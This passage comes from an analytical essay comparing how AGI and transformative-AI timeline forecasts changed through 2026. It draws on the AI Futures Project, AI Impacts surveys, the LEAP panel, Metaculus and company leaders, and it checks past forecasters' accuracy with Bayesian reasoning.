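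The February 2027 date deserves the least weight because filtering assumes that the model is correct and the world is one of its rare fast cases. When something seems to happen that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may also be wrong. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model in August and put the other 10% on a rival that gave the same speed-up a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, she should be slightly more confident in the rival (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04) than in the original (0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036), and the rival might give a quite different date.

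In the typical simulation that passes the filter, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. In early results from the company P-Zero Research, which the group cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But models also designed useless tests for METR, which suggests their research taste is weaker than that.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's mistake in its parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result. In November they had new data but not yet a corrected model.

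The table collects the two forecasters' medians. Because the milestones change from row to row, only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Early 2030s | Starting point |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | — | 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with less speed-up before full automation |
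| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data and parameters |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | New ways to set the date, with little effect |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's evidence from Anthropic |

Comparing April 2026 with November understates the change. A forecaster who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 must also expect an Automated Coder by then. Lifland's date for automated coding therefore moved at least two and a half years earlier between April and November.

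### Replies to the November update

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were describing the same thing. He also warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the dates a lot.

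Others doubted the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic as saying that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Naam criticised both the group's forecasts and METR's chart.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later changed his mind. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably also increased the compute available for experiments, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not an increase in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli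 expects AI assistance and the extra experimental compute to matter about equally. If so, each would account for a factor of about 1.4 in a twofold speed-up, instead of AI accounting for 1.7. METR has unpublished evidence that might settle how much each contributed.

Tadepalli also tested whether the claimed help from AI is plausible. In Greenblatt's model, AI would have to make researchers about seven times as fast to make overall progress 1.6 times as fast. The same calculation implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best models, and Tadepalli doubts its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies researchers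 are only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

This is a useful check because what people would sacrifice is harder to exaggerate than a productivity multiple. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already capable, so the answers don't include the benefit of GPT-5.2 itself. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher than 1.12.

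He also cites Google DeepMind, which caught up in public models during the autumn even though its reported results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should fall further behind. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on models that outsiders haven't seen.

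Tadepalli's objection to the forecast for white-collar work doesn't depend on METR's numbers. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but an AI that can do that research might still need data from medicine, law or management that takes years to collect. Nothing METR saw at Anthropic bears on how long that would take. The group's model treats the step from automating AI research to automating white-collar work as more AI research, so evidence of faster research brings both dates forward. Someone who already expected that step to be slow can accept everything in METR's report and still reject a 35% to 65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028.

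## How far did surveys, panels and forecasting platforms move?

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few professional AI forecasters. Most AI researchers never publish a date, so their forecasts have to be collected through surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four since 2016.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and later rounds covered six conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the questions in the 2016 and 2022 rounds as almost identical.

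AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It told them to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labour", which concerns occupations instead of tasks.

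| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2116 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent numbers come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page for the latest round, and the most recent dates come from Portfolio. The 2016 figure for full automation is less comparable than the others because it is the median answer of 100 years given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), while the later figures come from averaging respondents' probability curves.

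The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, so the expected wait got shorter only because six years had passed. The date then moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. By December 2024 it had moved another five years earlier.

AI Impacts didn't publish that last round until September 2026. When the researchers answered, OpenAI's first reasoning model had been out for three months and DeepSeek had not yet published R1. The 2042 figure therefore doesn't reflect how researchers reacted to the agents of 2025 and 2026.

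That date is also not unusually early by older standards. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Their milestone was easier, requiring machines only to do most professions as well as a typical person, and they surveyed different groups of people. Still, a forecast of "the 2040s" made in 2013 would have needed little change by 2024.

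### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The 69-year gap in the 2023 round is hard to explain, since an occupation consists of tasks. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, for generations before it can take over the remaining jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may have been thinking of jobs that people will want a human to do, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

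Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. A third answer points to the same problem, though. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s. But the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033, and 10% by 2043. AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI covers, so its chance should be at least as high. (One figure averages everybody's curves and the other is a median, which could account for some of the difference but probably not a factor of five.)

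Distant dates are also less reliable because half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually no more than 50 years ahead. For those people, any date after about 2073 depends on the curve the researchers fitted to their answers, so the 2116 figure is partly a result of which curve they chose. Adamczewski deals with the disagreement by combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range describes the respondents' views more fairly than either median.

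The changes between rounds look more trustworthy than the dates, because the expected waits for HLMI and full automation fell by similar proportions each time, however respondents interpreted the two questions. The wait for HLMI, measured from the year of each survey, fell from about 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of a little over a third. In the next round they fell by 25% and 20%.

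Wording mattered much less when AI Impacts asked about risk. Its *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about outcomes like human extinction got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. But 5% is an obvious answer for something that seems unlikely but possible, so the similar medians may not mean that researchers have firmer views about extinction than about dates.

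### Who answers

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. It then removed nearly a quarter of the replies because it had invited those respondents by mistake.

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a related concern about the links between AI Impacts' backers and effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

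Grace and colleagues checked whether some kinds of researcher were less likely to respond, and found similar response rates for most groups. This helps with traits that can be looked up, but not with the opinions of people who didn't respond. Non-response bias probably affects the dates more than the trend, since the same sort of people are likely to have ignored each round. It could also affect the trend if interest in AI risk has changed who responds, and the fall from 15% to 10% is some reason to think it has.

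The survey's shortage of researchers from the leading companies could also bias the dates, because those researchers have probably seen the most capable models. If they expect faster progress than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, a survey that fully represented them would give earlier dates.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. They answer monthly surveys about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

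In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. Its strict definition requires a commercially available system that beats the 2025 performance of 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures become roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and their median moves to about 2057.

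The panel first answered this AGI question in 2026, so its answers don't show whether dates moved. The Forecasting Research Institute did repeat a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

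Among people who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. In 2025 the superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely outcome, and nine months later they most often chose level 8. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

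This question comes closer to transformative AI than the AGI question, because level 9 is defined by reference to agriculture. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 by 2040 and 11% to level 10, or 35% in all. That is well above the roughly 20% they gave to AGI by 2039. Part of the gap arises because the 35% is an average, which a minority of very confident experts can pull up. But the two answers are compatible, since AI could transform the economy while failing to beat top professionals in a few occupations. Reporting only the panel's AGI date makes the experts look more sceptical about AI's effects than they are.

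In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tournament used Metaculus's definition of AGI, which requires a robot, and LEAP's doesn't.

A better comparison is with Samotsvety, a team of successful superforecasters who have studied AI more closely. In 2023, using the tournament's definition, they gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Two groups with excellent records in ordinary forecasting put similar probabilities on dates 18 years apart. Samotsvety had the advantage of forecasting after ChatGPT's release, and had shortened its timelines since 2022. But people join a team like that because they already think AI is important, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap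 comes from knowledge and how much from selection.

### Metaculus since 2020

The prediction platform Metaculus has two long-standing questions on AGI, each with four tests that a single system must be able to pass.

For "weakly general" AI, according to Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the tests are:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person by conversing with it
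- a score of at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- a result at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learning to explore every room of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The tests for the first "general" AI are harder. A post copied on Longterm Wiki lists passing a much more demanding Turing test, assembling a detailed model car (a 1:8 scale Ferrari) or something equivalent, averaging 90% on the MMLU knowledge test with at least 75% in every subject, and scoring 90% on a set of programming problems with one attempt at each.

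| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| After ChatGPT | January 2026 | — |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| February 2026 | — | 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. That month passed without Metaculus closing the question. By February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had already moved later, to October 2027, and by the following summer it was in 2028.

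Most of the drift after early 2025 could have happened without forecasters changing their minds, because a median date moves later whenever time passes without the milestone being reached. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the median date moved eight months later for weakly general AI and seven months later for general AI. Since 16 months had passed, forecasters expected a shorter wait for both at the end of the period than at the beginning.

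In the summer and autumn of 2026, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier by more than two years. On 20 June, the median was February 2033, with the middle half of the probability between March 2029 and June 2041. Four months later, it was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in between, but METR had not yet published its report on Anthropic, the evidence that the AI Futures Project found most persuasive.

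The October range for weakly general AI begins on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The range can begin in the past because Metaculus dates the milestone from the first public description of a system later found to qualify. Forecasters gave about a 25% chance that such a system had already appeared. Proving that a system qualifies takes either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers, and in a dispute the question's author and two AI experts vote. Companies have little to gain from showing that their models can play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so part of the remaining wait may be for someone to provide that proof.

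The robotics requirement matters more in the harder question. OpenAI's o1 already averaged more than 90% on MMLU in 2024, and contest programming has since become one of reasoning models' strongest skills. The model car and the difficult Turing test are the main requirements left. A forecaster who became much more optimistic about AI research but not about robots would have little reason to change their date for this question.

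The platform's October median for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence at the beginning of 2030, several months before the median date for an AI that can build the model car. The sum is loose, because medians don't strictly add and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But many of these forecasters may well expect robots to be among the last things to arrive.

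### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates and the vaguest definitions. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours summarised their position as AGI within two to five years, with a 25% chance by 2026. A Greek version of a Bloomberg column on Insider.gr reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. The following month, Metaculus forecasters still put their stricter milestone four years away.

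Leaders of AI companies raise money from investors who are betting on AGI, and people who expect AGI to take 50 years are unlikely to start such companies. Both facts bias their forecasts towards earlier dates, even if they are honest. However, 80,000 Hours considers them among the most accurate about recent progress, though they have been too optimistic, and guesses that their dates are off by perhaps only a few years. Some independent evidence also suggests that companies don't always exaggerate. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company's August 2026 claims had understated how fast its research was accelerating. But those claims were about the present, and predicting when AGI will arrive leaves far more room for wishful thinking.

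Ordinary researchers' timelines may have moved closer to those of company leaders since the last AI Impacts survey. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, for a total of 65%. The survey defined AGI loosely, as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and its sample was tiny, so the result is at most a hint of what a proper survey would find.

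### Which dates can be compared

| Group | Milestone | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Full automation of labour | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | Spring 2026 | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | Spring 2026 | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 |
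| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Metaculus's general AI | 2022 | 25% by 2048 |
| Samotsvety | Metaculus's general AI | 2023 | 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | October 2026 | 50% by September 2027 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2026 | 50% by November 2030 |
| Company leaders | AGI, with no clear definition | January 2025 | Within 2 to 5 years |
| Cybernews respondents | AGI, loosely defined | October 2026 | Median answer of 3 to 5 years |

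The safest comparisons are between rounds of the same question, such as HLMI in 2022, 2023 and 2024, or Metaculus in June and October 2026. Comparing LEAP's experts with its superforecasters is also fair, because both groups answered the same question in the same weeks. The tournament, Samotsvety and Metaculus use the same definition, but their forecasts were made at very different times.

HLMI is a harder milestone than LEAP's AGI in most respects, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should come later. Yet the AI Impacts respondents expected HLMI by 2042, while the LEAP experts expected AGI by 2050, even though they had seen 16 more months of progress. Definitions can't explain a difference in that direction. Either the LEAP experts are more sceptical, or people give much earlier dates when asked about "every task" in the abstract than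 when they have to think about every occupation. The gap within the AI Impacts survey is a good reason to suspect the second explanation.

### Why the groups stay apart

Another LEAP question shows that forecasters who have seen the same data differ in how far ahead they rely on the trend. In April 2026, AI could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success, by METR's measure. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so this implies a slowdown to one doubling every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public expected it in 2037. The experts evidently knew the trend but relied on it only for the next eight months. The AI Futures Project relied on the same kind of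 trend for years ahead and expected it to steepen.

Whether that caution is reasonable depends partly on what kind of progress a person thinks AGI needs. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough and only 19% said current methods were enough. Respondents to a larger survey, for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), were not asked for a date, but 76% of the 475 thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds this view can keep a late date even if AI systems beat every benchmark, because they don't count better versions of existing systems as evidence that AGI is near.

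People also differ over how long an AI ability takes to have visible effects in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but only a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Panelists forecasting when their colleagues will agree that AGI exists may include some of this delay, while a company leader thinking about the next model has no reason to.

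People who interpret the evidence identically can still disagree widely if their initial estimates were far apart. Suppose one researcher thought there was a 2% chance of AGI by 2035 and another thought there was a 20% chance. Both then decide that the models of 2026 are five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 than if it doesn't. The first should now estimate 9% and the second 56%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 18 points to 47.

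## Were forecasters right to change their minds?

Most forecasters who revised their dates between 2022 and 2026 moved them earlier. A few, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, pushed theirs back in 2025 and then moved them earlier again. We can't judge from the new dates whether these changes were justified, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and people can change their minds for good reasons and still be wrong. But many of the same people also made forecasts about test scores, revenue and jobs that can now be checked.

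### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 ("short timelines") and a 70% chance of arriving later or never ("long timelines"). A new model then gets a high score on a hard test. She thinks a score like that had a 90% chance of happening by now if timelines are short, and a 30% chance if they are long. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, tells her what to do:

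new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if timelines are short / chance of the result if timelines are long)

Her old odds of short timelines were 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The result was three times as likely under short timelines as under long ones, so her new odds are 9 to 7, which is a probability of 9/16, or about 56%.

How far a forecaster should update on a model's score depends only on the ratio between the score's probability under short timelines and its probability under long ones. If she initially gives short timelines a 30% chance, and the score had a 9% chance under short timelines and a 3% chance under long ones, she should end up at 56%, even though the score would have surprised her either way. If it had a 90% chance under both, she should stay at 30%, however impressive the model is.

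She also has to be willing to lower her forecast. A failure on the test had a 10% chance under short timelines and 70% under long ones, so it would have cut her probability of short timelines from 30% to about 6%. Before the release, she should have given the high score a 48% chance (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3). Weighting the two possible new forecasts by their chances gives 0.48 × 56% + 0.52 × 6%, or about 30%, so she should not have expected the test to change her forecast on average. If she had expected a higher average, she would already have had a reason to raise her forecast.

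### Repeated moves in one direction

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to himself in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. The essay is about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the same logic applies to timelines. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet using the newest ones still made him feel that AI had become real. If a model is about as good as someone predicted, seeing it should hardly change their forecast, so a large change suggests they never fully believed the prediction.

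He also says that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will later grow x-fold. For example, someone at 10% today should see at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 40%, because 25% of 40% is already 10%.

The survey dates look suspicious by this standard. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier in every round after the first, by a total of 19 years. Median dates naturally drift later as years pass without the milestone, which makes a series of earlier dates more surprising. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* compares such patterns to a share price that falls every day for 20 days, even though investors should have noticed the trend and sold sooner.

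Some of the delay may come from how forecasting platforms average predictions. If most users entered 80% before the news changed and a few new users enter 10% each day, the average falls slowly even though everyone who is paying attention has already changed their mind. According to the same post, Metaculus's formula reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

But a forecaster can move repeatedly in one direction without having made a mistake. Bayes' rule requires the average of her possible future forecasts to equal her current one, but she can still be more likely to move one way than the other. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should expect to become more confident, and the large chance of a tiny rise is balanced by the small chance of a huge drop. Likewise, if the forecaster's 30% was right given what she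 knew, there was a 30% chance that timelines were short. If they were, most of the evidence would keep pointing that way, and her dates would keep moving earlier.

AI researchers, Metaculus users and Hinton all shortened their timelines around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they were reacting to much the same systems, so their revisions don't count as several separate surprises. A run of earlier dates is a reason to suspect bias, but one run can't establish it. Forecasts with known outcomes are a better test of whether forecasters were biased.

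### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on each of four AI benchmarks at the end of every June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

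The forecasters also expected 57.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. The MMLU and MATH results were both outside their 90% intervals. The forecasters were close on video recognition and slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures. Steinhardt himself had found their MATH forecasts surprisingly aggressive, especially the forecast that the score would pass 50% by 2025.

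Unlucky timing made the miss on MATH look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the last day that counted. If Google had announced it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters also gave far too low a probability to a jump that large, and a separate team of experienced forecasters gave a range whose middle was well below 50% even for 2026.

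Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU was at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Metaculus did about as well. The paid forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, even though their deadline was a month after he published his forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues interpret the contest as showing that machine-learning researchers improved in the second year while superforecasters' estimates stayed too low. Two benchmarks and a handful of self-selected experts are too little evidence for a general rule, but they do show that people could correct the error once they had noticed it. This supports forecasters who shortened their timelines partly because they had underestimated progress before.

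### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives a larger sample. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. The table shows the probabilities that superforecasters and experts gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

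| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Bayes' rule can also be used to compare the two groups of forecasters. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI should have moved to about 79% confidence in the experts on that result alone. She shouldn't multiply the ratios from all four rows, though, because the same surprise, the speed of progress in language models, affected them all.

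The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

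Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how much long-run risk a person saw. The superforecasters' record on AI is a good reason to discount their caution about next year's test scores, but a weaker reason to discount their dates for AGI. Still, some of their longer forecasts were very confident. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. By Carlsmith's limit, the superforecasters should have been at least 90% sure that later evidence would never raise their estimate to 10%.

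### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started its standing panel, LEAP, in 2025, after AI had beaten expectations for several years, but the panel's forecasts were still too low. Its median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult competitive-programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

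The experts forecast that AI would reach a 3.4-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR posted a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the experts were still answering.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October, including his own. He had joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most people expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts were somewhat closer, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

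| What people forecast | Who | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
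| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest survey is the main exception to Todd's conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the survey's 421 participants were mostly fairly new to AI, and that half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median benchmark forecasts were good overall, though too high for SWE-bench Verified. Their forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were much worse. They underestimated revenue by half, and they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

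Todd found two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He had also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, and so does a rise from 10% to 20%. If the odds keep doubling each year, a forecast that adds two points a year after a rise from 2% to 4% will be far too low within a few years.

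Some forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025. That August, Greenblatt extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days. Giving the slower trend a lot of weight was defensible then because it had more years of data behind it, even though progress went on to follow the faster one. By spring 2026, almost another year of evidence supported the faster trend, and forecasters were right to shorten their timelines again. Those who reversed direction between those dates may have followed the evidence both times.

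Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd thinks they were right. His own revenue forecast may be wrong in the other direction, since his median for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts varied more in accuracy. In January 2026 she predicted what AI would be able to do by December, and in August she reviewed the results so far in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts and progress in games was a little ahead, while video and practical organisation were roughly on schedule. She had given a 20% chance that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was still clearly far from doing so. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones about 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

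### The miss in mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054, according to Todd. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the proof is right, AI solved such a problem about 28 years earlier than the median researcher expected.

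The optimists were surprised too. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted one, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The claims from 2026 have gone through very different amounts of checking:

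- Several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, including on its hardest problem, which none had solved the year before. The problems have known solutions, so marking them is straightforward.
- By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that formal proof checkers accepted, according to Cotra. These programs verify every logical step, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.
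- In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with formal proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).
- Nobody had formally validated the Navier–Stokes result by 24 October, when Todd wrote that this could take several years.

The most famous claim is therefore one of the least certain. If the Navier–Stokes proof fails, the researchers' 2054 forecast won't have been refuted yet. But AI would still have gone from solving about 7% of the competition problems in MATH in August 2021 to settling open questions five years later, so a forecast of another 28 years would still look poor.

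How much this should shorten a forecaster's timeline depends on what else they expected. Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check a finished proof. A forecaster who thought original mathematics required the same general insight as running a laboratory should shorten their timeline a lot, while one who already saw it as an extreme case of a checkable task has less reason to.

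### The record of AI 2027 and of company leaders

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by estimating how fast events have moved compared with the scenario's timeline. Observer (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group put progress at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. In August, the group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take 22 to 29 months.

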